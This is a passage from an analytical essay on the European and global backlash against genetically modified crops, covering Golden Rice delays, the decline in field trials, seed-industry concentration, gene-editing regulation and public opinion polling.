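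Bangladesh approved the same crop in October 2013, and farmers there have grown it since 2014. Researchers from the International Food Policy Research Institute and their partners later ran a randomised trial in 200 villages, giving farmers Bt seedlings in half of them and the same variety without the Bt gene in the other half. Yields were 51 percent higher with the Bt plants, and farmers used less pesticide. The US government's aid agency, which favours GM crops, paid for the trial, but random assignment makes the result hard to dismiss. Indian growers face the same caterpillar and have very probably missed similar gains. Ramesh's request for independent tests was reasonable in 2010, but such tests take a few years and the moratorium has lasted far longer.

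Kenya's government banned imports of GM food in November 2012. Two months earlier, the French biologist Gilles-Éric Séralini and colleagues had reported tumours in rats fed a herbicide-tolerant maize. The study used few rats, from a strain that often develops tumours anyway, and the journal retracted the paper as inconclusive in November 2013. Kenya kept the ban for nearly nine more years, until the cabinet lifted it on 3 October 2022 during the worst drought in four decades. Opponents sued, and in March 2025 the Court of Appeal suspended GM imports and planting again while it considered a challenge from a small farmers' group.

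The Kenyan case fits the claim that fear outlasted the evidence for it. How far Europe was responsible is harder to establish. The United States argued before the WTO panel that the European halt had led poorer countries to restrict GM trade and research, as the UN trade body UNCTAD recounts. Ludlow, Falck-Zepeda and Smyth, in *Risk-appropriate, science-based innovation regulations are important*, blame the Cartagena Protocol, the treaty that spread part of the European approach. In their comparison, 19 of 49 parties to the treaty had adopted GM crops, against five of six countries outside it. They concede that this does not prove cause, and governments that disliked GM crops may simply have been readier to sign. (Stuart Smyth, one of the three, has held a research chair that seed companies helped to fund.)

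### Golden Rice

Rice plants make beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A, in their leaves but not in the grain. Around 1999 Ingo Potrykus, Peter Beyer and colleagues inserted genes that restart the process in the grain and turn it yellow. They meant the rice for countries where poor families eat little else, and they arranged for poor farmers to get the trait free. A lack of vitamin A blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight.

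The Philippines approved Golden Rice as food in December 2019 and in July 2021 became the first country to permit commercial planting. Farmers began growing it the next year. By then, food regulators in Australia and New Zealand, Canada and the United States had raised no safety objection to it. MASIPAG, a Filipino farmers' network, went to court along with Greenpeace and others, and on 17 April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the planting permits for Golden Rice and a Bt aubergine. The judges invoked the precautionary principle, citing scientific disagreement and weak official monitoring. In August they refused to reconsider, so the government's remaining option was an appeal to the Supreme Court. The planting ban was still in force in 2025.

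Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, estimated how much a ten-year delay of Golden Rice had cost India. They started from the 2.3 million years of healthy life that India loses each year to vitamin A deficiency, through early death, blindness and illness. Using the pessimistic scenario of a 2008 study that Qaim co-wrote, they assumed the rice would save about 204,000 of those years annually, or 9 percent. They valued each year of healthy life at $500, a deliberately low figure, and subtracted about $20 million for publicity and plant breeding. They discounted the future at 3 percent a year, so a benefit that arrives ten years late is worth 74 percent as much.

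| Valued as of 2002 | Rice introduced in 2002 | Rice introduced in 2012 | Loss from delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy life-years saved | 5,567,000 | 4,142,000 | 1,425,000 |
| Benefit minus costs | $2,764 million | $2,056 million | $707 million |

The article is better known for another number, $199 million a year. This is the least harm that the Indian government must have feared for waiting to make sense, though people sometimes mistake it for the loss. Suppose officials fear that the rice might do irreversible harm, see a 50 percent chance that it will prove harmless, and expect to find out in about ten years. Introducing the rice at once is worth $2,764 million minus the feared harm. Waiting is worth $2,764 million × 0.5 × 0.77, or about $1,067 million, where 0.5 is the chance that the rice proves harmless and 0.77 allows for the time lost. Waiting is therefore better only if the feared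 harm exceeds about $1,697 million, which comes to $199 million a year when spread over ten years with interest. Wesseler and Zilberman treat this figure as a measure of the opposition's power.

In their model, opponents also have a reason to raise new fears just before a decision. A dollar of feared harm counts as much as $1.63 of ordinary cost if officials expect an answer in ten years, but $1.89 if they expect one in two years, because waiting then costs less.

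Some of the assumptions make the estimate conservative. Under the optimistic health scenario, the feared harm would have to exceed $11.6 billion. But the assumed start date of 2002 strongly favors the rice. By the same formula, if breeders had needed until 2010 to produce a usable variety, the loss by 2012 would fall to about 320,000 life-years and $159 million, valued as of 2010. If they had needed until 2012, the loss would be zero.

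The only Golden Rice in 2002 was a weak prototype with about 1.6 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram. Greenpeace objected that a two-year-old would have to eat three kilograms of rice a day to get enough vitamin A. Wesseler and Zilberman reply, correctly, that children eat other things too, but the prototype would still have added little vitamin A. Syngenta's scientists did not report a version with up to twenty times as much beta-carotene until 2005. The health estimates come from a study published after that, so the model in effect applies the benefits of a later rice to Indian children in 2002.

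### Whether the rice was ready

Dominic Glover of the Institute of Development Studies in Britain and the American anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone studied the breeding of Golden Rice in the Philippines and attributed its delay mainly to problems with the plants. They wrote in 2016 that the rice was still not ready for farmers and that they had found little support for blaming activists. Protesters destroyed a field trial in August 2013, but other trials went ahead. The International Rice Research Institute, which led the breeding, found that its leading candidate yielded less than the local varieties it was meant to replace. Indian scientists later crossed the same candidate into a popular Indian variety and got stunted, pale plants. They reported in 2017 that the inserted DNA had landed in a gene that helps the plant transport a growth hormone. By then the institute had switched to another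 version, which the Philippines eventually approved.

This seriously weakens the estimate for India. Wesseler and Zilberman infer the opposition's power from the delay itself, so they attribute to the opposition even the years that breeders spent on a bad plant.

In *Golden Rice*, Wesseler and Zilberman (2016) answered that they had taken the 2002 date from what experienced breeders expected at the time. They also argued that regulation had slowed the breeding. Regulators approve each insertion of the same gene separately. Testing several insertions for approval would have been very expensive, so developers picked one and spent years crossing it into local varieties. If they had put the genes directly into many varieties and tested them in parallel, one failure would have mattered much less.

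The reply is plausible, and it explains why a single bad insertion could cause such a long delay. It does not justify 2002 as a start date, since cheaper approvals would not have made the prototype any stronger. It also changes what the backlash can be blamed for, because US regulators adopted insertion-by-insertion approval too, without a comparable backlash forcing them to.

Poor crop performance does not explain Golden Rice's setbacks after about 2017. Bangladesh's rice research institute applied to release a local variety in November 2017, and by 2025 the government had neither approved nor rejected the application. In the Philippines, farmers were already growing the rice when a court stopped them.

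## The case that the backlash moved research and control elsewhere

Some scientists and officials think much of the research the backlash discouraged in Europe went ahead anyway, in other countries, in larger companies or by other methods. In *A decade of European field trials with genetically modified plants*, Lheureux and Menrad (2004) expected large companies to keep moving their trials abroad, small ones to stay out of GM work, and young plant scientists to leave for the United States. Lheureux had worked at the European Commission's research centre, so this forecast did not come from the seed industry. Ten years later, plant scientists from seven European countries gave a similar warning in an open letter, according to FeedNavigator's *EU crop research may be relegated to second tier status* (2014). If these warnings were right, Europe lost influence over the technology without doing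 much to stop it.

### The fall in field trials

Before a company or university can test a GM plant outdoors in the EU, it must notify the national authorities, which send a summary to an EU register. The European Commission's *GMO Field Trials in Europe and Worldwide* (2008) counts 264 notifications in that register for 1997 and 56 for 2002. Lheureux and Menrad counted only notifications for plants and found a 76 percent drop between 1998 and 2001. Both counts include some trials that never took place.

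Notifications recovered to 111 in 2007, partly because new countries had joined the EU, then fell again. Ichim (2020), in *The more favorable attitude of the citizens toward GMOs*, reports an 89 percent drop over eight years, to about ten a year between 2014 and 2018. Rising public fear is unlikely to explain the second fall, since the share of EU citizens who named GM organisms among their main environmental worries fell from 30 percent in 2002 to 19 percent in 2011. By then, companies had little reason to test crops they did not expect to sell in Europe.

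The remaining trials covered a narrower range of work. Maize rose from 26 percent of notifications between 1991 and 2001 to 57 percent in the years to 2007, while vegetables fell from about 9 percent to 1 percent. Universities and public institutes had tested a wider mix of plants than companies, including fruit and trees. Their share of notifications fell from about half to 15 percent within a few years of the new directive, while large companies' share rose from about 35 percent in 2003 to almost 80 percent in 2007. However, large companies had submitted 65 percent of notifications in the 1990s, so much of this rise was a return to their earlier share.

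Spain received 30 of the EU's 41 new applications for GM field trials in the first months of 2012, according to Farmers Weekly's *Number of GM field trials in Europe in decline*, and large companies testing crops they had already developed accounted for most of the total.

### Destroyed plots and the cost of guarding them

On 17 June 1997, green activists and members of the Confédération Paysanne, a radical French farmers' union, destroyed a Monsanto rapeseed trial. *The GMO case in France* (Kuntz, 2014) treats this as the start of a planned campaign that later reached public laboratories. ISAAA's *GM Research Vandalized in Europe* (2010) summarises a list of more than 70 attacks on university and government research in Germany, Britain, France and Switzerland, also compiled by Marcel Kuntz, a French plant biologist who supports the technology. Most of the targets were trials meant to assess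 safety.

Activists destroyed some trials that were studying questions opponents had raised. In June 2007 they trampled maize at Forchheim in Germany, where a government-funded project was studying how to grow GM and ordinary maize near each other, according to GMWatch's *More attacks on coexistence trial field*. At Colmar in eastern France, the public institute INRA ran a trial of GM grapevines guided by a local committee that included opponents of GM crops. Even so, 65 other activists pulled up the vines in August 2010, according to *“Interactive Technology Assessment” and Beyond*.

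The best figures on the cost come from Switzerland, which is outside the EU. In 2005, Swiss voters approved a moratorium on commercial GM crops that exempted research, and the government funded a programme to study the crops' benefits and risks. Scientists near Zurich planted wheat that resisted a fungal disease in spring 2008, and attackers damaged much of it in June. The researchers put up a double fence with barbed wire and a motion sensor, and hired a guard with a dog to watch the field day and night during the growing season.

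*Government regulation and public opposition create high additional costs for field trials* (Bernauer, Tribaldos and colleagues, 2011) reports the extra costs at this site and a second one near Lausanne. For every euro spent on research, the project spent another 78 cents on security, 31 cents on keeping the modified wheat from spreading and 17 cents on official supervision. The security costs resulted from sabotage and the threat of it, while the other two resulted mostly from regulation.

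Security at Rothamsted, a British research institute, cost even more. Its scientists had engineered wheat to give off a scent that aphids use as an alarm signal, and in the laboratory the scent repelled them. The field trial began in 2012. The research cost £732,000, fencing £444,000 and other security about £1.8 million, according to Farmers Weekly's *9 questions about the GM wheat trial answered*. Some of the protection also served other trials. In the field, the modified wheat had as many aphids as ordinary wheat, Scientific American reported. Laboratory work alone would have missed this, and few universities could afford a field trial at that price.

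The Swiss government later set up a permanent guarded site, so that research groups no longer have to pay for their own security. Agroscope, the national farm research institute, began testing gene-edited barley there in 2024.

### BASF's move to North Carolina

In January 2012 the chemical company BASF announced that it would move the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business from Limburgerhof, Germany, to Raleigh, North Carolina. It blamed the move on resistance from consumers and politicians and expected to cut 140 jobs in Europe, according to Chemistry World's *German chemical giant moves its transgenic plant operations*. BASF also stopped developing crops meant only for European fields. These included Amflora, a starch potato that the EU had approved two years earlier, and Fortuna, a potato that resisted late blight.

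BASF's explanation is direct evidence that the backlash moved research elsewhere, but the move was only partial. The company closed sites in Germany and Sweden, yet Spudman's *BASF moving subsidiary & stopping GM development* (2012) lists Ghent and Berlin alongside Raleigh as its continuing research centres. The business had also operated in North Carolina since 1998, close to its main customers.

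Later cuts had other causes. In January 2013, BASF ended its remaining European potato applications. In the same announcement, it dropped a project on more nutritious maize to concentrate on yield (BASF, 2013). In 2016, it announced that it would scale back its network of plant biotechnology sites in North America as well as Europe and keep the projects with the best commercial and technical prospects (BASF, 2016). European hostility can explain why the company gave up a blight-resistant potato for European farmers, but not why it shrank its North American research.

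### Quality traits and minor crops

A quality trait changes the product itself instead of helping the farmer, for example by making an oil healthier or a fruit slower to soften. In a 2009 article in Nature Biotechnology, Gregory Graff, David Zilberman and Alan Bennett followed several hundred quality-trait projects through development. The flow of new projects grew for most of the 1990s and then shrank from about 1998, and very few products reached shops. The researchers linked the reversal to the European halt and to tighter regulation, which made such products a worse investment.

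This would be an important loss from the backlash, because shoppers had complained that GM food offered them nothing. But Lheureux and Menrad found that EU trials of quality traits declined over a period that began in 1995, before the backlash, and they note a similar decline in the United States. They suggest a commercial reason. Growers have to keep high-value grain separate from ordinary grain all the way to the buyer, and such expenses had kept conventionally bred crops with special qualities rare. The backlash probably did not start the decline, though it may have deepened it.

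The evidence on minor crops is stronger. Approval costs roughly the same for a crop grown on 30 million hectares as for one grown on 3,000, so a developer can recover the cost much more easily on maize than on lettuce. In 2010 Jamie Miller and Kent Bradford of the University of California, Davis, found hundreds of recent scientific papers on modified fruits, vegetables, nuts and ornamental plants, but almost no new products. The exceptions include a virus-resistant papaya, which university scientists got to Hawaiian growers in 1998, and a non-browning apple, for which a small Canadian company won American approval in 2015.

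Approval costs are one obstacle, and market acceptance is another. Gifford (2026) surveyed 402 American growers of sorghum, a grain that gets far less investment than maize, and found that 63 percent were open to planting gene-edited varieties. The growers worried more about whether consumers and export markets would accept the grain than about the technology itself.

### Mergers and seed contracts

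A few companies now dominate the seed trade. The US Department of Agriculture estimates that Bayer and Corteva supplied the seed for about 72 percent of American maize land and 66 percent of soybean land between 2018 and 2020. High approval costs favour large companies, and critics of regulation often blame it for this concentration.

But much of the concentration has other causes. American courts and patent officials allowed patents on living organisms and then on plants in the 1980s. Chemical companies bought seed companies in the 1990s because a herbicide and a crop that tolerates it sell better together. Several of these purchases came before the European halt. The mergers of 2017 and 2018, when Dow joined DuPont, ChemChina bought Syngenta and Bayer bought Monsanto, followed a fall in crop prices that had reduced sales of seed and chemicals. If the backlash had been the main cause, concentration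 should have been lower in the United States, where opposition was weaker.

Ownership also gave companies control over who could study their seed. Buyers of GM seed had to sign agreements that forbade research, so a university scientist who wanted to test a crop needed the company's permission. In February 2009, a group of 26 American scientists who worked on maize insects complained to the EPA, which regulates Bt crops. They said the restrictions made truly independent research on many important questions impossible. Most withheld their names because they depended on the companies for seed and money.

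Kenneth Ostlie of the University of Minnesota said that three companies gave him permission in 2007 to compare how well their maize resisted rootworm, but Syngenta withdrew its permission the next year and the study had to stop. The complaint concerned the same group of crops for which the EPA had set a weaker refuge rule than most of its advisers wanted. The scientists affected were among the few people able to check the results of that rule.

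After the complaint, the American Seed Trade Association drew up principles for wider access, and several companies signed general agreements with universities and government laboratories, but the companies still largely set the terms. The restrictions came from patents and sales contracts in the United States, where the backlash was weak, so they are evidence against the idea that research would have stayed open without opposition.

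### Risk studies, markers and gene editing

Public opposition also increased some kinds of research. The European Commission counted about €70 million in EU grants for GM safety research between 1985 and 2000, and about €200 million between 2001 and 2010. Without adjusting for inflation, annual funding rose from less than €5 million to €20 million. Reason's *Anti-Biotech Superstition Being Beaten Back In Europe?* repeats the plant scientist Jonathan Jones's figure of €300 million over 25 years. Some of the later money paid for studies of how to trace GM grain and keep it separate, which companies needed to do mainly because of the new labelling rules.

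Breeders also had methods that the GM rules didn't cover. In marker-assisted breeding, they cross plants in the ordinary way and then test the seedlings' DNA for a marker that lies close to a useful gene, so they can discard most seedlings without growing them to maturity. Greenpeace promoted the method as an alternative to GM crops. But its growth is poor evidence that European rules diverted breeders, because seed companies in the United States also adopted it heavily as DNA tests became cheap.

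Herbicide-tolerant rapeseed is a better example. Breeders can produce it by mutagenesis, which means damaging a plant's DNA at random with chemicals or radiation and keeping any useful mutants. The EU exempts older forms of mutagenesis from its GM rules, so a company could sell European farmers a trait that would have needed full approval if produced by inserting a gene. Nine French organisations went to court over such plants, and the French judges referred the case to the EU's highest court, according to *The history of GM crops in Italy*.

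On 25 July 2018 the court ruled that the exemption covers only methods with a long record of safe use (Gelinsky and Hilbeck, 2018). Gene-edited plants therefore came under the full GM rules, including those for field trials, even if the edit could have happened naturally. The organisations had wanted to restrict an older method, but the ruling mainly restricted gene editing, which is newer and more precise.

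The EU's new law, Regulation 2026/1388, will largely reverse this for lightly edited plants once it begins to apply in July 2028, but it does not settle who will own the plants. Parliament first wanted to ban patents on them, but the final law allows patents and relies mainly on a public list of those patents. EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) reports complaints from critics that lawmakers failed to protect breeders, farmers and consumers. Corteva and the Broad Institute, an American research centre, have jointly licensed patents on the editing tool CRISPR for farming since 2017, so easier approval will not by itself stop small breeders from depending on large patent owners.

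England changed its rules earlier, with the Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act 2023. The Act removed plants from the GM rules if their genetic changes could have arisen naturally or through traditional breeding, and regulations made in 2025 created a process for bringing them to market. A British company, Tropic Biosciences, has used this process for a banana that does not go brown when cut. The government has confirmed that the banana qualifies as precision bred, and it now needs clearance from the Food Standards Agency. In GMWatch's *Gene-edited banana may not be “precision bred” after all*, the geneticist Michael Antoniou objects that Tropic never directly compared the full DNA of the edited banana with that of its parent, and so could have missed unintended changes.

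Europe, including Britain, has had about 100 field trials of gene-edited plants since 2016, according to Testbiotech's *Field trials of NGT plants* (2026). Testbiotech, a German group critical of the technology, also finds that the public can learn very little about the British trials now that they need no formal approval.

### Diversion or decline

The fall in European trials of GM crops had mainly European causes. American trial notices were near their highest level between 1998 and 2002, reaching 1,141 in 2002, when European notices were at their lowest. If companies had simply lost interest in GM crops, American trials should have fallen too.

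Fewer than half of the missing European trials probably moved to the United States. An American notice covers one year, whereas Lheureux and Menrad found that a European one covered 2.6 years on average, so the drop from 264 to 56 European notifications is equivalent to about 540 American notices a year. *Europe sees sharp decline in GMO research*, a 2003 news report reposted by GMWatch, puts American numbers at 900 to 1,100 a year at the time. Even if the whole difference between 900 and the 2002 peak had come from Europe, it would account for fewer than half of the lost trials. Some of the rest may have gone to China or South America, where trials were increasing, but much of the work probably stopped. The calculation is rough because the two systems also count trial sites differently.

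The United States is also an imperfect comparison, because American farmers export much of their grain. In 2004 Monsanto shelved a herbicide-tolerant wheat after growers warned that buyers in Europe and Japan would refuse it. European opposition could therefore have contributed to a decline that occurred on both sides of the Atlantic, such as the one in quality traits.

Gene editing offers a cleaner test because England has relaxed its rules, while the EU's simplified procedure does not begin until 2028. If European rules have been diverting research, trials by small companies and universities should grow faster in England than in the EU until then, and EU trial numbers should recover afterwards, especially for fruit and vegetables. If neither happens, weak demand is the better explanation. Tropic's banana does not help distinguish between these explanations, because farmers would have grown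 it in the tropics whatever Europe's rules were.

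## Whether opponents misjudged the risk or distrusted those in charge

People who think the backlash against genetically modified crops did mostly harm tend to believe that opponents got the science wrong, in which case better information should have changed their minds. Those who think it improved governance tend to believe that opponents distrusted the companies and officials in charge, saw no benefit for themselves and had no say. If so, winning them over would have required different institutions, and facts about safety would have done little.

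### What the Eurobarometer polls counted

The most quoted polls are the Eurobarometer surveys, in which opposition to GM food rose steeply between 1996 and 1999. In Britain it rose from 33 to 53 percent, according to the original series in *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2005* (Gaskell, Allansdottir and colleagues, 2006). These percentages exclude about half the people interviewed.

Interviewers asked whether GM food was useful, risky, morally acceptable and worth encouraging. The researchers counted only the "decided public", meaning people whose answers fitted one of three common patterns: support without seeing a risk, support despite seeing one, and opposition. *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union* (Gaskell, 2000) also gives each pattern's share of everyone interviewed across the EU.

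| View of GM food | 1996 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Support, no risk seen | 16% | 10% |
| Support despite a risk | 16% | 11% |
| Opposition | 20% | 24% |
| Other answers or undecided | 48% | 55% |

Opponents rose from 39 to 53 percent of the decided public, but only from 20 to 24 percent of all interviewees. Support fell by 11 points, and most of that fall was offset by a rise in mixed views and indecision. The polling firm MORI found a similar pattern in Britain, according to the Taipei Times (2003). About half of Britons had opposed GM food since 1996, while the share in favour had dropped from over 30 percent to 14 percent.

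### Mad cow disease, American soybeans and Dolly

The 1996 interviews took place in the autumn, about six months after the British government's admission about mad cow disease. British opposition to GM food was still fairly low, so the beef scandal cannot have turned most people against it directly. The scandal more likely made them more willing to believe later warnings.

Bonny (2003), in *Why are most Europeans opposed to GMOs?*, describes this process in France. Blood contaminated with HIV had reached patients, and the authorities had been slow to act on asbestos. Many people concluded that companies and officials would disregard a health risk to protect their own interests. The first American shipments of GM crops then arrived in late 1996. Traders had mixed GM soybeans with ordinary ones, so shoppers could not avoid them.

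The evidence that the cloning of Dolly the sheep turned people against GM food is weak. Scientists in Scotland announced in February 1997 that they had cloned her from an adult cell, and Gaskell recalls that newspapers went from "The World's first" to "Hitler's dream" within a day. The Eurobarometer surveys on biotechnology did not ask about animal cloning until 1999, so there is no earlier figure to compare. Optimism about biotechnology had also been falling for years before the announcement. Among Britons with an opinion, optimists led pessimists by 53 points in 1991, 26 in 1996 and 5 in 1999.

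A later trigger did concern GM food. In August 1998 Árpád Pusztai, a biochemist at the Rowett Research Institute in Scotland, said on television that GM potatoes had harmed rats. The institute suspended him. In February 1999 a group of scientists defended him, and British newspapers covered the story heavily for weeks. The Royal Society judged the experiment flawed, but campaigners treated the suspension as a cover-up.

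Mohorčich describes research by Gaskell on press coverage, which found that hostile opinion was correlated with the amount of coverage but not with its tone. Heavy coverage may make people suspicious, or editors may print more about things their readers already fear.

### Why people accepted GM medicine

Europeans accepted genetic engineering more readily in medicine than in food. In 1999, among those with an opinion, 87 percent supported genetically engineered medicines, such as insulin made by bacteria that carry human genes, while 47 percent supported GM food. More than half of the people who supported these medicines thought the drugs carried some risk. Gaskell's explanation is that people tolerate a risk when they can see a benefit, and that the first GM foods offered shoppers none.

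In the 2005 survey, 56 percent of Europeans said they would buy GM food if it were healthier and 51 percent if it contained less pesticide residue. Only 44 percent would buy it if the authorities had approved it, and 36 percent if it were cheaper. Price may matter more to people when they shop than when they answer a survey. From 1996 the British supermarket Sainsbury's sold a cheap, clearly labelled paste made from GM tomatoes, and Nettleton (1999) writes that the paste sold briskly before the chain dropped GM food.

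The surveys cannot show that the missing benefit caused the opposition. Someone who already dislikes GM food may call it useless for that reason.

The polls give mixed support to the idea that distrust caused the opposition. Bonny reports that 71 percent of Europeans said in 2001 that they did not want GM food, but only 56 percent thought it dangerous. At least 14 percent therefore rejected it without thinking it dangerous. Ninety-five percent wanted the right to choose. In 1999, more people thought the biotechnology industry was doing a bad job for society than a good one.

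But opposition did not fade as trust in the industry returned, as it should have if distrust had been the main cause. Between 1999 and 2005, French opinion of the industry rose from 35 points negative to 37 points positive, while support for GM food among French people who had made up their minds fell from 35 to 29 percent. Gaskell and colleagues suggest that by 2005 people were thinking of medical companies when pollsters asked about the industry, which would weaken the contradiction but not remove it.

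### Objections on principle

Many opponents may object on principle, in which case neither safety data nor better institutions would change their minds. Scott, Inbar and Rozin looked for such people in an online survey of Americans in the summer of 2013 (*Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, 2016). Of the 803 whose answers they could classify, 64 percent opposed the genetic engineering of plants and animals. Among these opponents, 71 percent agreed that governments should prohibit it no matter how great the benefits and how small the risks.

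The researchers called this group absolutists. They asked everyone to imagine people eating GM food and rate how disgusted they felt from 1 to 9. Absolutists averaged 5.5, other opponents 4.4 and supporters 2.6. In a separate pilot study, 35 percent of those who answered before reading ten arguments for GM food were absolutists, compared with 29 percent of those who answered afterwards. Chance could explain that difference.

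The survey question has two weaknesses. It covered animals as well as plants, which may have raised opposition. It also asked people how they would judge GM food under conditions they did not believe in.

Gray and Schein (2016), in *No Absolutism Here*, compare the survey question about GM food with asking whether child prostitution should stay illegal no matter how great its benefits. Nearly everyone would say yes because they cannot imagine any benefits, but they would still object because of the harm to children. Gray and Schein reanalysed the survey and found that absolutists' support for restrictions depended heavily on how risky they thought GM food was, and that disgust explained almost nothing more.

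The psychologist Edward Royzman and colleagues tested the question used to identify absolutists in *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food “Morally Absolutist”?* Over five studies, they found that most apparent absolutists had misunderstood the question or could not give a valid answer. When the researchers clarified it and screened out people who could not answer it, the share of absolutists fell close to zero. They also helped opponents imagine a world in which GM food was safe and useful, and most said they would welcome it if that were the case.

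This is strong evidence that beliefs about harm matter even to people who say they don't. Still, the opponents who give the absolutist answer are the most committed. *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food* (Inbar, Scott and Rozin, 2025) surveyed 1,599 people and found that 81 percent of opponents in the United States, 87 percent in Germany and 93 percent in France gave this answer. They were less willing than other opponents to eat GM food and more willing to campaign against it.

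### What opponents knew

The best-known evidence that opponents were simply mistaken is a 2019 article by Fernbach, Light and colleagues, *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least*. They gave 501 Americans 15 true-or-false statements about science, such as "Electrons are smaller than atoms". The more strongly people opposed GM food, the better they thought they understood it and the lower they scored. In a follow-up, 73 percent of respondents named food safety or health as their main reason for opposing GM food.

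The link was weaker in Europe. In new samples from France and Germany, strong opponents again rated their own understanding highly, but their lower test scores could have been due to chance. In the 2005 Eurobarometer, opponents in both countries did know less, but in France the correlation between knowledge and opposition was only −0.16, so knowledge accounted for less than 3 percent of the variation in opposition.

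The researchers did not teach participants anything, so their work cannot show that learning genetics would make people less hostile. The test also did not cover who owns the seed or who checks it. Americans' greater acceptance did not come from being well informed. In a 1999 Gallup poll cited in *Consumer Concerns About Biotechnology* (2000), half of Americans had heard or read little or nothing about biotechnology.

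Britain came closer to testing the effect of information in 2003, when the government sponsored GM Nation?, a national debate on GM crops. Its organisers gave 77 members of the public two weeks to learn about the crops. The participants became more willing to believe that the technology could help medicine and poor countries, but also more worried about its risks. The group was small and there was no comparison group, so this is weak evidence against the idea that informing people would have overcome their opposition.

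### Labels in Vermont and in American law

Labels on GM food give shoppers no new information about safety, but they let shoppers choose whether to eat it. If people opposed GM food partly because they lacked that control, labels should reduce opposition. Vermont made them compulsory on 1 July 2016. In a 2018 article in Science Advances, Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk used more than 7,800 survey responses from before and after that date to compare changes in opinion in Vermont with changes in the rest of the country. They estimated that the labels had reduced opposition to GM food by 19 percent.

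The Vermont evidence supports the control explanation better than any of the polls do, but it comes from only one small state. The Vermont and national responses also came from separate surveys, and something else may have changed in Vermont at the time. The state's law was in force for only about four weeks before Congress overrode it, although many companies had already printed the labels.

Labels may still drive customers away from a product. In *Signaling impacts of GMO labeling on fruit and vegetable demand* (Yeh, Gómez and Kaiser, 2019), more than 1,300 people chose among strawberries, apples and potatoes with different labels. Demand for unlabelled produce rose once some of the produce carried a GM label. In *GMO Food Labels Do Not Affect College Student Food Selection*, by contrast, students who disliked GM food chose the same items with or without the label. If people can avoid GM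 food, they may become less hostile to it in general but still choose not to buy it.

Most Americans wanted labels on genetically modified food, but the food industry resisted them for years. In 2012 it spent about $46 million to defeat a California ballot measure that would have required them, and the measure lost by three points. After Vermont passed its own labeling law, food companies backed a weaker national law to avoid a different rule in every state, and Congress passed it in July 2016. The Department of Agriculture issued the detailed rules in 2018, and they became mandatory in January 2022.

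The standard uses the word "bioengineered", which *Shaping Consumer Perceptions of Genetically Modified Foods* (Howell, Newcomb and colleagues, 2025) describes as an attempt to clear up consumers' uncertainty. The 2018 rules let companies print a scannable code instead of words and exempted refined ingredients with no detectable modified DNA, though European rules cover those ingredients.

Together, the studies suggest that most opponents did fear harm, and that some of the fear rested on mistakes. Correcting the mistakes would probably not have been enough, because the corrections would have come from companies and officials people doubted, and the food offered them nothing they wanted.

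### Why Europe changed its policy and the United States did not

Americans were friendlier to GM food than Europeans were in the late 1990s, but opinion explains less of the policy difference than one might expect. In 2005 Canadians viewed GM food much as Europeans did, yet Canada is one of the world's largest growers of GM crops. Participants in a public deliberation in British Columbia strongly distrusted the oversight of GM food, according to *Willingness to Pay for Enhanced Mandatory Labelling of Genetically Modified Soybean Oil*.

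Within Europe, 75 percent of the decided Dutch public supported GM food in 1999, and British support was back to 63 percent by 2002, close to its 1996 level. The halt in approvals still covered both countries. By the 2010s, about 65 percent of Americans opposed genetic engineering, compared with 83 percent of Germans and 91 percent of the French (Inbar, Scott and Rozin, 2019, *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral*), but no American ban followed.

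The United States also had a trigger event. In September 2000 campaigners found traces of StarLink, a Bt maize that regulators had approved only as animal feed, in taco shells, and companies recalled hundreds of products. Yet Mohorčich reports that 58 percent of Americans said in 2001 that insect resistance would make them more likely to buy a food, up from 51 percent in 1999. The question stressed the benefit, so the 58 percent is a poor measure of overall support, but support did not collapse as it had in Europe.

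Rachel Schurman and William Munro, in *Fighting for the Future of Food* (2010), emphasise the role of supermarkets. A few large chains dominated grocery sales in much of Europe and sold many products under their own names, so campaigners could threaten a chain's reputation directly. The head of Iceland Foods, the first chain to drop GM ingredients, was a member of Greenpeace. According to Gaskell, its rivals followed mainly to protect their market position.

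People then took the withdrawals as confirmation of their fears. "We've been eating these unsafe things for years and nobody told us," people said in Gaskell's focus groups. This account explains very well why shops stopped selling GM food, but it explains the law less well, since a shop can drop a product without any change in regulation.

In a 2009 article, the economists Gregory Graff, Gal Hochman and David Zilberman looked instead at the chemical industry. European companies had less reason to fight restrictions on GM crops because they sold a large share of the world's pesticides, which Bt crops partly replace, and had fallen behind American firms in GM seed. But Novartis, a Swiss company that sold pesticides, was seeking European approval for a Bt maize in 1996. The motive also existed before 1998, while the EU was still approving GM crops.

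Thomas Bernauer and Erika Meins argued in 2003 that campaigners had split European industry. Food manufacturers and shops abandoned the seed companies to protect their brands, whereas American farmers, processors and seed companies mostly stayed united. This explanation fits the evidence better because it accounts for when the industry's influence weakened. Bonny notes that the issue also helped campaigners, rescuing the French branch of Greenpeace from serious financial trouble.

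David Vogel places the dispute in a longer history in *The Politics of Precaution* (2012). The United States often had stricter health and environmental rules than Europe until about 1990, after which Europe's were often stricter. Vogel attributes this change to public alarm, sympathetic officials and a greater willingness to act on incomplete evidence. Green parties had entered government in several countries, including France in 1997 and Germany in 1998, but only two of the five governments that declared the halt in June 1999, France and Italy, had Green ministers.

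The voting rules explain more. In 1999 EU ministers had 87 votes in total, with more for larger countries, and a crop needed 62 to pass. Any group with 26 votes could block approval, and the five governments had 30. In January 1997 the Commission had broken a deadlock by approving Novartis's maize over the objections of most governments, which caused an outcry. It refrained from doing so during the halt, then broke another deadlock in 2004 to approve Bt11 sweet maize.

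In the United States, federal agencies could approve a crop without asking the states, and opponents needed a new act of Congress to stop an approval, while European opponents needed to persuade only a minority of governments. Canada fits this explanation too, because its federal officials approve crops without a vote of the provinces.

The split in European industry and the rules that let a minority of governments block approval therefore best explain the difference together. Public opinion helped campaigners, but other places with similar opinion adopted different policies.

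Better records could test this. If countries usually changed their votes on GM crops when a new party took office, while public opinion stayed the same, parties mattered more than the public. Sales figures from the late 1990s could show whether shoppers stopped buying labelled GM food before supermarkets withdrew it, which would mean the chains were responding to their customers. If sales held up until the withdrawal, as Nettleton's account of the tomato paste suggests, campaigners had persuaded the chains before they persuaded shoppers.

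## Whether stricter rules led to safer outcomes

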